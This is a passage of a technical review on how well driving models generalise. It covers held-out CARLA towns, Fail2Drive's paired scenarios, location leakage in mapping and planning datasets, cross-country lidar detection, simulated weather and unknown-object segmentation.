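Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, trained three policies by reinforcement learning in Town 2 and tested them in five towns. The policies differed mainly in how they were rewarded. ChatScene-PPO used a reward designed by experts. VLM-RL compared each scene with fixed descriptions of good and bad driving, using a model that relates images to text. The new policy, DriveVLM-RL, added a larger model, used only in training, that assessed danger from several frames when something such as a pedestrian appeared.

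| Policy | Town 2 (training town) | Town 1 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Town 5 | Average of the four new towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 14.3% |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 0% | 6.8% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 3% | 5.8% |

DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate in the training town but the lowest in the other towns. Its rate fell by 51 percentage points, or 90%, while ChatScene-PPO's fell by 26 points, or 64%. This is weak evidence that ChatScene-PPO performs better in new towns. If each policy drove ten routes per town in each of three training runs, the averages amount to 17 successes in 120 trips for ChatScene-PPO, 8 for the third policy and 7 for DriveVLM-RL. Nine of ChatScene-PPO's 17 successes were in Town 1, and the policies had almost the same success rates in the other three towns.

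The large fall for all three policies is much clearer. It is also larger than the effect of doubling the cars in Town 2 from 20 to 40, which reduced DriveVLM-RL's success from 57% to 33%. Town 4 has motorways and Town 5 has roads on several levels, so they differ from Town 2 in road type as well as layout.

These policies trained in Town 2 and did worse in Town 1, the reverse of the result for Dosovitskiy and colleagues' systems, so one town being harder can't easily explain both results. Route length may explain part of the drop in Town 1, though. ChatScene-PPO drove more than twice as far per trip there as in Town 2 but completed a smaller share of each route, so the routes in Town 1 must have been longer.

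Huang and colleagues emphasise that DriveVLM-RL had the slowest collisions in every new town, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. Slower collisions are an advantage, but the policy failed on 94% of trips in the new towns while averaging only about 0.3 collisions per trip, so most of its failures there were not crashes.

### A new town without traffic

In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) removed all other road users and kept the weather at clear noon. They trained agents in Towns 5 and 6 and tested them in Towns 3 and 4. Each agent learned to predict how a scene would develop and practised driving in its own predictions. The standard version completed 5.3% of trips in Town 3 and 33.4% in Town 4.

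The researchers' improved version was also trained to predict a summary of what the camera would show next and to avoid internal features that revealed which of the two training towns it was in. Its success rates were 36.6% and 85.6%, compared with 12.5% and 53.4% when it had only the prediction goal. With only the second goal, the agent barely moved and completed no trips.

The streets were empty and the light never changed, so neither other drivers nor the weather could cause a failure. Khanzada and Kwon describe the test as one of road layout, but the towns also look different. A simpler version of the agent, trained on images with random changes in brightness, contrast, blur and noise, completed 29.5% of trips in Town 3 and 80.0% in Town 4, so this change alone produced most of the improvement. Appearance may therefore have caused much of the standard agent's trouble, but varied images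 might have improved driving just as much in the training towns. The study reports no success rates for those towns, so we can't check this or calculate the generalisation gap.

The agent also received no navigation instructions at junctions, so it could fail a trip by taking a reasonable turn. Its 36.6% success rate in Town 3 therefore does not mean that it drove badly on the other 63.4% of trips.

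Each town had only six test routes. In Town 3, the agent trained on varied images completed 98% of trips on one route, 74% on another and none on the other four. The reported 95% confidence interval for its success rate, 27.6% to 31.4%, reflects only the variation between five training runs. Treating the six routes as the sample gives a rough interval of 0% to about 76%. The improved version had some success on all six routes, which is better evidence of general driving ability than its seven-point lead in average success rate.

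### Why a benchmark can miss the gap

A test on new routes can easily be mistaken for a test in a new place. Huang and colleagues' ten test routes in Town 2 did not occur in training, but the town has only about 1.4 km of road. By the end of training, DriveVLM-RL was driving 1.3 km per episode, so it had almost certainly driven every street on the test routes. If the team had tested only on these routes, the 57% success rate would have looked like a measure of how well the system drives in unfamiliar places.

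Few towns are available for these tests. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes many studies that use CARLA's standard towns, numbered 1 to 10. These towns are public, so a town stays held out only if developers don't train in it. Developers of end-to-end models also tend to collect their own training data and report scores on fixed, published routes. Two models can therefore have the same score even if only one of them trained in the test town.

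A test on new streets can still repeat scripted events from training. For example, a parked car may block the lane in both, just on different streets. Fail2Drive avoids this by adding changes to its routes that are absent from training.

Short routes make the gap between familiar and new towns look smaller. Suppose a car fails on average once every 10 km in familiar towns and once every kilometre in new ones. If failures occur at random, it will complete 98.5% of 150-metre routes in familiar towns and 86% in new ones, a gap of about 12 points. On 2 km routes, it will complete 82% and 14%, a gap of 68 points. Its failure rate per kilometre is ten times as high in new towns at either route length, so testers should report that as well as the success rate.

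Developers can also tune a system for published routes, as may have happened with the home benchmarks that Gao and colleagues identified. The CARLA Leaderboard has separate routes for training, validation and testing, so a developer could run the same frozen system on both the validation and test routes. If the two sets were equally hard, the difference in score would estimate how much tuning had raised the validation score.

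Developers can tune for the scoring formula even when the test routes are secret. An entrant could work out a good moment to stop without having seen the test streets. A system may also have a map of a secret route. According to CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, a system could request a simulated sensor that supplied a detailed map of the roads, and version 2.1 still lists one. A car that uses this sensor drives an unknown route with a prior map, as a robotaxi does, so its score is weak evidence of how it would manage without one.

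## Simulation tests that change one thing at a time

A held-out town differs from the training towns in layout, buildings and traffic at once, so a worse result there does not show which difference caused it. *Fail2Drive*, published in April 2026, narrows down the cause by arranging its 200 CARLA routes in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and goal. One is a familiar route, with either a standard CARLA situation or nothing special on the road, and the other adds or replaces one thing.

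All the routes lie in Town 13, a map of 100 square kilometres with suburbs, industrial districts and countryside, and they average 219 metres. Developers may not train on the new scenarios or objects. The 17 new types of scenario fall into four groups, according to what the car should do:

- Ignore something irrelevant, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.
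- Steer around something unfamiliar, such as a car parked at an odd angle or roadworks with some of the usual parts missing.
- Slow down for something that looks unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing where the familiar route has a pedestrian.
- Do something that standard CARLA data rarely demonstrates, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or staying behind people who are walking in the lane.

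### Calculating the gap

TransFuser++, a driving model that combines a camera with a laser scanner, succeeded on 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the changed ones. That is a drop of 17.4 percentage points, or 22.2% of its success rate on familiar routes. Across the seven learned models in the test, the average success rate fell 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%, and the average relative drop was 22.8%.

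The relative drop can make a weak model look more fragile than a strong one. UniAD lost 8.7 points, half as many as TransFuser++, but its relative drop was 24.0% because it succeeded on only 36.3% of the familiar routes. The gaps are also imprecise. Treating each route as one sample gives a rough 95% interval of 5 to 30 points for TransFuser++'s loss, though accounting for the pairing could narrow it.

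The table covers the four models that drove the familiar routes reliably. Each score is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate on the changed routes, so a model that never succeeds scores zero. The relative change from the familiar routes is in brackets.

| Model | Ignore | Slow down | Steer around | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2%) | 77.0 (−8%) | 40.4 (−31%) | 47.2 (−44%) |
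| HiP-AD, six cameras | 82.3 (+4%) | 70.9 (−6%) | 40.8 (−27%) | 42.6 (−47%) |
| SimLingo, one camera and a language model | 86.8 (−6%) | 71.1 (−9%) | 45.9 (−32%) | 31.2 (−64%) |
| PlanT 2.0, true object positions | 82.9 (−14%) | 86.6 (−6%) | 36.2 (−44%) | 36.7 (−60%) |

The models held up fairly well when they only had to ignore something or brake for it. Three of the four coped with snow, stickers and other coverings on stop signs. SimLingo's stop-sign offences rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, but it still recognised the signs. CARLA penalised it for stopping too far from the line.

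The large drops in the last column are harder to interpret because the familiar route lacks the hazard in all four of that group's scenario types. A model that drives along an empty road and then hits a wall on the same road has faced a harder task as well as a less familiar one. The comparison is clearer when an animal replaces a pedestrian, because the right response is the same on both routes.

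The harder routes are solvable. A rule-based expert, which reads the state of the simulated world directly, had a success rate of 95.3% on them, down only slightly from 97.0%. But Fail2Drive had extended the expert's rules for these scenarios, so the result does not show that rules generalise. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested the extended expert in a situation its rules did not handle. A vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres free for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs.

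### Cues that stand in for blocked space

Roadworks in standard CARLA scenarios always combine a warning sign, a row of cones and a blocked lane. A model can get through training by reacting to any one of these, and the recordings don't show which one it uses. *Fail2Drive* separated them by removing parts of the scene. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 without the cones, although the large sign still stood in the road. TransFuser++ had learned to react to the sign and PlanT 2.0 to the cones, rather than to the blocked lane.

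Unfamiliar obstacles gave similar results. All four models scored between 11 and 23 when they had to avoid objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles, even when the objects were large and in plain view. The objects' graphics are probably not the reason, because many of them came from the same source as CARLA's own. In one example, an obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s laser data, but the model detected no object there.

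Some collisions had causes other than poor detection. At one fully blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected the blocking vehicle and still planned to drive at full speed. The right response was to stop and wait 60 seconds, after which the simulator removed the obstacle. The models' training had included passing obstacles but not waiting for one to disappear, and they mostly continued along the lane. SimLingo also kept driving when it was behind people walking in the road, and it collided in 87% of these scenarios. Its language output often described a nonexistent car or cyclist ahead, which suggests that it was reusing phrases from training.

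One test put a large wall across the road, and all four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. Most of the walls carried a life-size photograph of a road. SimLingo planned a path into the picture and identified a vehicle in it. The photograph cannot fully explain the failures, because the models also failed at a wall with a plain brick pattern, and TransFuser++ has a laser scanner that measures distance regardless of what the picture shows.

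Some of these habits can change without training on the test scenarios. After Zhong and colleagues retrained SimLingo with DAgger, it slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, even though its training still included none. They suggest that it had learned a more general habit of braking when something blocks its path.

### True positions and wrong plans

PlanT 2.0 gets the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator rather than from cameras or lasers, so its mistakes cannot come from failing to detect them. Its success rate still fell from 85.0% to 58.0% when the routes were changed, the largest relative drop of the seven, and it ended up below TransFuser++.

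Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had already investigated why the planner fails. They moved objects around in its input and observed how the plan changed:

- When they shifted roadworks to the opposite lane or the roadside, the model still swerved as if its own lane were blocked.
- When they placed the car closer to an obstacle than usual, the model did not steer more sharply, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. The expert that supplied the training data had always changed lanes in nearly the same way.
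- When they turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to overtake, the planned speed jumped even with traffic coming the other way. The expert only pulled out when the road was clear, so in the data a turned car could always proceed.
- When they placed the car less than six metres from a parked vehicle that was about to pull out, the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h. Training had never included such a late manoeuvre.

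These were open-loop checks of single plans, but *Fail2Drive* later confirmed the model's sensitivity to cones in closed-loop tests. A mailbox on the centre line made the model swerve, probably because cones often stand in a similar position.

The position data was accurate but incomplete. It left out fences, for example, and the model sometimes scraped along them. The only static obstacles in the model's training came from roadworks, so training did little to teach it how other objects should affect its path. The extended expert also has exact information and passes 95% of the changed routes, so the difference seems to come from how each planner was prepared to use that information.

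### A familiar town

Fail2Drive does not require developers to keep Town 13 out of training, and at least four of the seven models had trained there. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists Town 13 among the model's training towns. Almost 40% of the training data for the main version of PlanT 2.0 came from that town. TCP and UniAD trained on the dataset of Bench2Drive, another set of short CARLA routes. *FedE2E* (2026) counts 695 Town 13 routes in that dataset. Orion may also have trained in Town 13, since *CoT4AD* (2025) reports that Orion's question-and-answer data describes Bench2Drive scenes.

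It is unclear whether the version of TransFuser++ tested in *Fail2Drive* had trained on Town 13. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained it both with and without that town in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, and *Fail2Drive* does not specify which version it used. HiP-AD's developers reported results on Bench2Drive, whose entrants usually train in its test towns, but this does not establish where HiP-AD trained.

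Fail2Drive therefore mostly measures new conditions in a familiar place. The comparison within each pair still holds, since both routes use the same road. But a car in an unfamiliar town would face both new conditions and a new town, and the 22.8% drop does not include the effect of the new town.

That effect can be large. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 km and also lie in Town 13, PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 on a version of the driving score that does not reward stopping early. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left Town 13 out of training, PlanT 2.0's score fell to 13.4 and TransFuser++'s fell from 4.9 to 2.1. Part of the fall may come from less varied data rather than the unfamiliar town, because the team replaced the missing Town 13 examples with repeats from elsewhere.

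### Rare situations for planners

interPlan tests whether planners can handle rare situations on real road layouts. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, started from nuPlan, a simulator that rebuilds recorded traffic, and added cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars or new destinations. The result is 80 scenarios, ten of each type. As with PlanT 2.0, the planners receive the positions of objects, so the test leaves out perception.

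The best existing planner was PDM-Closed, which uses hand-written rules to follow the middle of its lane. It scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios and 42 on interPlan. The best two learned planners scored 25. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so it stopped behind the crashed cars at every accident site and scored zero there. These results are further evidence that planners fail in unfamiliar situations even without perception errors, and that rule-based planners fail in situations their rules don't cover.

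The 50-point fall is not a generalisation gap as *Fail2Drive* defines it, because the ordinary and rare scenarios are not paired and Hallgarten and colleagues also changed the scoring, for example by giving zero to a planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle. A planner can still fail the task and score well. PDM-Closed scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios without ever reaching the correct lane, because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong one.

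The same team then added a language model that chose a manoeuvre once a second, such as overtaking or waiting, and left the exact path to PDM-Closed. The best version scored 53. A larger language model from the same family scored 48, and its failures were often due to poor decisions. *RAD-LAD* (2026) has since reported a score of 74 for a planner that combines language-based reasoning with broader rules, including rules for changing lanes. Some of that progress comes from programming in the manoeuvres that PDM-Closed lacked, so not all of it shows that planners can improvise.

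### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

A car that cannot handle a situation might still be safe if it notices the problem and slows down or asks for help. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested this idea with an ensemble, a group of models trained on different random samples of the same expert drives. Given a scene x, model k rates each possible plan y by log q_k(y | x), the logarithm of how likely an expert would be to drive that way. The disagreement score is the variance of these ratings across the models:

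u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)]

The models tend to agree on scenes that resemble their training examples. Their ratings can differ widely on unfamiliar scenes because the training data constrains those ratings less.

The ensemble can also choose a cautious plan. For each plan it takes the rating of the most pessimistic model, and then it picks the plan for which this worst rating is highest:

y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

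A further term favours plans that end near the goal. Suppose three models rate two plans that both reach it:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.7 | −6 | 5.6 |
| Plan B | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 | −4 | 0.2 |

Model 1 alone would select A, and so would the average. The cautious rule selects B because model 3 rates A as very unlike expert driving. Perhaps only model 3 learned from an example that shows why A is dangerous.

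Filos and colleagues trained the models in CARLA's Town 1 and tested them on road features that they had not met in training. The success rates were:

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of the same type | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst rating | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Both ensemble methods recovered from some shifts that a single model did not. Neither was clearly better, since each type of road had only four to seven routes, with ten trials per route. Even the cautious planner failed at more than half of the roundabouts. An earlier method called Learning by Cheating had a success rate of almost 100% in Town 2 after training in Town 1, but only 8% in the roundabout trials, so a high score in a held-out town is little evidence of how a method will handle road features that the town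 lacks.

To test detection, the team recorded the warning signal four seconds before the crash in 50 crash scenes for each method. Disagreement among the ensemble's models was a useful warning, but a single model's rating of its own plan was not. The team then had the car request a demonstration from CARLA's autopilot whenever disagreement exceeded a threshold, and use it to update the models. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, although the method can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

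The threshold was set to limit missed alarms, and the main results do not include a false-alarm rate. On the road, false alarms matter a great deal because dangerous surprises are rare. Suppose a car meets one every 1,000 km, drives at 36 km/h and checks for unfamiliar scenes once a second. It makes 100,000 checks per surprise, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms for every real one.

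Disagreement also cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share. The four models that hit the walls in *Fail2Drive* all kept driving, even though they differed in design and sensors. An ensemble of similar models trained on the same data could well have agreed on the same wrong plan.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Bulat and colleagues measured something close to both error rates, but for a driving model's decision to stop rather than for a separate alarm. They parked a car on each side of a road and narrowed the gap between them in steps from 3.64 metres to zero. Each model made 24 runs at passable gaps and 12 at gaps that were too narrow. Driving into a gap that is too narrow is like a missed alarm, and stopping at a passable one is like a false alarm.

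TFv6, a recent relative of TransFuser++, stopped at all 12 blocked gaps but also at 8 of the 24 passable ones, a false-alarm rate of 33%. SimLingo and BridgeDrive, another learned model, never stopped at any gap, passable or blocked. TFv6's 12 correct stops out of 12 show only that its missed-alarm rate is below 22%, with 95% confidence. This bound assumes independent runs, but the runs used only four gap widths in one place.

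The error rates also varied so widely between scenes that no single pair of them can describe how well one of these models recognises danger. TFv6 hit the vending machine in all 36 runs, while TransFuser++ refused to pass it in 25 of 36 and got by cleanly in 8. When the team put two waste bins beside the machine on an otherwise open road, TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs. It refused even when nothing stuck out into the lane, which suggests that it was reacting to the clutter. The models did even worse at waiting for other cars. In 29 cases at a left turn across oncoming traffic, the gap was too short to cross safely. TFv6 waited in 6 of them, BridgeDrive in 3 and the other learned models in none.

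These mistakes can leave the driving score unaffected or even raise it. At the blocked gaps, SimLingo averaged 52.2 by pushing the parked cars aside or scraping past, while the models that always stopped scored about 40. Bulat and colleagues therefore propose "decision accuracy", the average of the share of passable cases that a model passes cleanly and the share of blocked cases in which it stops. A car that never moves scores 0.50. TFv6 scored highest among the learned models, at 0.60, and BridgeDrive scored 0.26 despite a higher driving score than most.

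Newer systems add a fallback to an existing driving model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks the model's planned path and proposes a recovery if the path is unsafe. It improved all three models tested on Fail2Drive, mainly by preventing collisions, and almost eliminated those with pedestrians and animals. Success rates also rose, so needless stops did not cancel out the benefit.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a set of programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle or timing a merge, that can take over steering or speed. Coding agents revised the skills in three stages, each based on failures in a different set of tests. The third stage used Fail2Drive, so the final system's results there no longer measure performance on unseen scenarios. A separate set of routes, used only for testing, gives better evidence. On those routes, one driving model's driving score was 25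 without the skills and 36, 44 and 52 after the three stages. The rise from 44 to 52 suggests that some of the fixes made using Fail2Drive also helped on other routes.

### From the simulator to the road

The percentages in these studies do not estimate how often real cars would fail. CARLA's training scenarios contain few kinds of obstacle, and Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of their tests because its game-like images and small number of scripted scenes let a model overfit to the simulator. A company that trains on millions of miles of real driving has data on roadworks with missing signs, badly parked cars and animals. Its cars might pass most of Fail2Drive's scenarios on a real street and fail at others that nobody has simulated.

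The simulator itself also causes some failures. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 nuPlan scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored badly. In 20, the simulation started the car in an impossible position or made an object appear out of nowhere, and in eight more the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. In CARLA, Bulat and colleagues ran the same model twice with an identical command and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, because the physics diverged after a collision. Without repeated runs, a small difference in score between two models may therefore reflect only this kind of variation.

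*Fail2Drive* describes robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. "Necessary" seems too strong if it applies to every driving system. A system trained only on real camera images might drive badly in CARLA because the graphics are unfamiliar but still drive well on real roads.

The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to real driving than the percentages, because a model can learn a shortcut from recordings of real streets just as it can from a simulator. Engineers can test a real system for a shortcut by removing the suspected cue on a closed track. The flooded-road incident behind Waymo's recall shows that real cars can also detect a hazard without responding properly. It is unknown whether a shortcut caused that mistake. A simulator could help to find out only if its water, road and car behaved enough like the real ones.

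## Tests on recorded driving from new places and conditions

Recordings of real drives avoid a simulator's artificial graphics and scripted events. Researchers split a collection of recordings in two, train a model on one part and score it on the other. They usually keep all the frames from one drive in the same part, but the recording cars drive the same streets many times. If one drive down a street is in the training data and another is in the test data, a model can score well by memorizing the street.

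### Maps drawn from memory

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measured this leakage in online mapping. An online mapping model draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car from its current sensor data, without a prior map. Most such models train on either nuScenes, which has about 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, or Argoverse 2, which has 1,000 in six American cities. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples were within five metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in Argoverse 2.

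With that much overlap, a model can recognise a building or a traffic sign and reproduce the map that went with it in training. Lilja and colleagues therefore divided both datasets by location and retrained several models. The table shows results for one of the best, MapTRv2. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the real map lines and adds fewer false ones. A predicted line counts as correct if it is within a set distance of the real one, and the score is an average over limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

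| Where the test samples come from | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, mostly or partly the same streets | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Other streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Other cities or city districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, MapTRv2's score fell by 46.5 points, or 64%, when it was tested on new places in the cities where it had trained. Testing it in other cities or districts lowered the score by only about five more points. The drop was smaller on Argoverse 2, which covers 17 km², compared with about 5 km² for nuScenes, and had less overlap between its original training and test areas.

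Each row of the table uses different test samples, so some of the loss could come from harder streets. Two other results suggest that the models memorised streets. A model trained on the original split correctly drew road edges that were hidden in every camera image, although it used only the current frame. Lilja and colleagues also gave MapTRv2 four times as many frames from the nuScenes training drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on new streets. Extra frames of the same streets greatly help a model memorise them but seem to hardly help it learn to map others.

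*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) found the same pattern within a single model, which combines the car's sensors with aerial photographs. On the original nuScenes split, with a mapped area of 100 by 50 metres, the model scored 90.1 in places the training drives had covered and 39.3 in places they had not. The second figure is rough because only 202 samples were fully outside the training area.

Some researchers have since changed how they test. *MapLightning* (2026) uses Lilja and colleagues' split of new streets as its main test. *ReSMap* (2026) still reports a score of 84.9 on the original nuScenes split, but warns that the overlap may exaggerate how well models generalise, and adds results from a split without it. New cities remain harder than new streets. The model in *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) scored 60.4 on Argoverse 2 in new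 regions and 43.4 in new cities.

### Whether memory improves the driving

A car can drive well with a poor map, so a worse map does not prove worse driving. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) looked for an effect on driving in NAVSIM, where the planner proposes a four-second path from one moment of a recording. If that path leaves the road or causes a collision, the score for the scene usually drops to zero.

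In NAVSIM's original split, 89.6% of test scenes are within four metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues made a geographic split that reduced this to 0.2%. They trained one copy of each planner on each split, then scored both copies on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. Only the copy trained on the original split might have seen other drives past the same places. Because the test scenes were identical, a difference in scores could not come from testing one copy on harder streets.

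| Planner | Score, original split | Score, geographic split | Gap where a training drive had passed | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser, cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR, cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras or lidar | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The planners with cameras did better after training on the original split, but only at places that a training drive had passed. Ego-MLP, which receives the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, lost about the same small amount everywhere. With a gap of six points, the share of scenes scored zero roughly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR.

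Planners seem able to memorise a place from driving examples alone, without also learning to draw a map. DiffusionDrive learns to draw a map during training, but when Poh and colleagues removed that task, the gap barely changed. DrivoR also showed a gap, although it never had the task.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached the opposite conclusion about DrivoR and considered memorised locations an unlikely explanation for its performance. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data and tested it there on a later version of NAVSIM, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Holding out two CARLA towns did not lower its performance either.

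Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes. Both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. The experiment used different planners and left out a stage of the later NAVSIM test in which software generates new views from beside the recorded path. Memory of the exact path might be less useful in those views. Scoring DrivoR on recorded scenes alone, after training without Pittsburgh, would help settle the question.

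For recorded scenes, Poh and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they traced the loss to places where memory could help and found it in every pairing of repeated training runs for two of the planners. Oddly, DrivoR did better in Pittsburgh when trained without Pittsburgh data. If that improvement was chance variation between training runs, variation of the same size could hide a loss of a few points.

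### Cars of the wrong size

*MapLightning* argues that overlap matters less when a model detects moving objects, since a car seen on one drive has usually gone by the next. Detectors have other problems in new places. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar detectors on five datasets and tested each detector on all five. A detector trained on KITTI, recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe, had an average precision of 11.9% for nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's American data. The same kind of detector trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3%.

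The German-trained detector found many of the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. The test counts a car as detected only if

volume of overlap / combined volume of both boxes > 0.7

A laser scanner usually measures only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to fill in the rest from the cars in its training data. German cars are smaller on average than American ones, so a detector trained in Germany can draw boxes that are too small for American vehicles. For example, if a vehicle is 5 metres long and 1.8 metres high, and the detector draws a box of the right width that is 4 metres long and 1.5 metres high, the overlap ratio is only (4 × 1.5)/(5 × 1.8) = 0.67 even if the box lies entirely inside the vehicle's outline, and the test counts a miss.

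When Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced the predicted box sizes with the true ones, the score rose from 11.9% to 77.1%. This helps identify the problem but isn't a practical fix, because nobody knows the true sizes in advance. Their practical fix needed only the average size of a car in the new place. They enlarged the cars in the German data, along with the laser points on them, to match the American average, then trained the detector a little further, which raised the score to 53.3%. Training the detector on ten labelled American scenes instead raised the score to 70.9%.

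Both remedies use information about the new place, so they show how little work engineers need to do to prepare a detector for a new country, rather than how well it performs without preparation. The comparison also changed the laser scanner along with the country, which makes their effects hard to separate. *AutoExpert* (2025) had the same problem when a detector trained on Argoverse 2 did very badly on nuScenes, and attributed the result to differences between the two datasets' lidar data.

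Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, improved detection abroad without any data from the new place. Detectors normally receive the coordinates of each laser point, measured from the sensor. A detector can use these as a shortcut, by learning where cars tend to be instead of what they look like. Malić and colleagues grouped neighbouring points and described each group only by its local shape:

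Σ = (1/N) Σⱼ (pⱼ − μ)(pⱼ − μ)ᵀ

Here pⱼ is one of the group's N points and μ is their average position. The matrix Σ describes how the points are spread out, and it stays the same if the whole group moves ten metres down the road. The change improved on the best earlier method by more than 21 points of mAP from Waymo to KITTI and by more than 12 from nuScenes to KITTI. The gain from Waymo to nuScenes was small. The nuScenes scanner records about 25,000 points per scan, compared with 160,000 in Waymo's data, and describing local shape better does not restore the missing points.

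### Fog, snow and failing sensors

Researchers often test perception in bad weather by adding simulated weather to recordings made in good weather. The scene stays the same, so a drop in accuracy must come from what they added. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are benchmarks of this kind, and nuScenes-C has 27 types of corruption at five levels of severity. In the version used in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), fog makes the camera images hazy, removes laser points according to their distance and weakens the remaining reflections. Rain removes points at random and shifts others slightly. Snow adds false points, and darkness affects only the cameras.

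*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent improvements. In simulated fog and snow, the new detector had an average precision of 86.7% for cars, compared with 62.6% for an earlier detector. The new detector uses the Segment Anything Model, a vision model trained on 11 million varied images to divide pictures into objects. Such a model may still pick out a car's outline when fog hides its texture.

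But Song and colleagues also trained the model on driving images altered with every type of corruption in the benchmark. The test conditions were therefore not new to the model, and the result shows how well a detector can handle fog and snow that its engineers anticipated. Training the model without some types of corruption and then testing it on those would show whether the robustness extends to other conditions.

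Sensor faults may be harder to handle than weather. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tested models that label each laser point as road, car, vegetation and so on. Every type of model had particular difficulty with interference between scanners, incomplete echoes and a change of scanner. Measured by error on corrupted data, none of the other models was more robust than the baseline model. The best of them scored 103.7% on a scale where the baseline's error is 100%.

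### Objects outside the list

A camera model of this kind gives each pixel a label from a fixed list. If the list has no entry for a crate, the model still labels the crate's pixels as road, car or something else on the list. Benchmarks of unknown objects test whether software can flag those pixels as unfamiliar. One such benchmark, RoadAnomaly, includes animals and unusual vehicles, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). The survey also distinguishes an anomaly, which is absent from the training data, from an obstacle, which may be familiar.

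The simplest method flags pixels whose best label has a low probability. It works badly, because a model can be confident about an object it has never met and unsure about the edge of a familiar one. *OoDDINO* (2025) gives results for Lost & Found, a set of real road scenes in the Fishyscapes benchmark:

| Method | Average precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the best label | 40.3% | 10.36% |
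| RPL, the earlier method that *OoDDINO* builds on | 70.6% | 2.52% |
| OoDDINO | 93.1% | 0.06% |

The last column gives the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. In an image with a million ordinary pixels, RPL would wrongly flag about 25,000 and OoDDINO about 600.

On another benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% precision with 2.9% false alarms. That was close to an earlier method's result on large, conspicuous objects, but on small obstacles the new method was 4.7 points more precise. The new method uses CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text.

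The benchmarks score pixels and do not test whether the car steers around the object, so these high scores do not show that the problem of unknown objects is nearly solved. An object missing from the label list can also be common in the images used to train a model such as CLIP, in which case it is unknown only in the sense that the system has no label for it.

### Pretrained models in new cities

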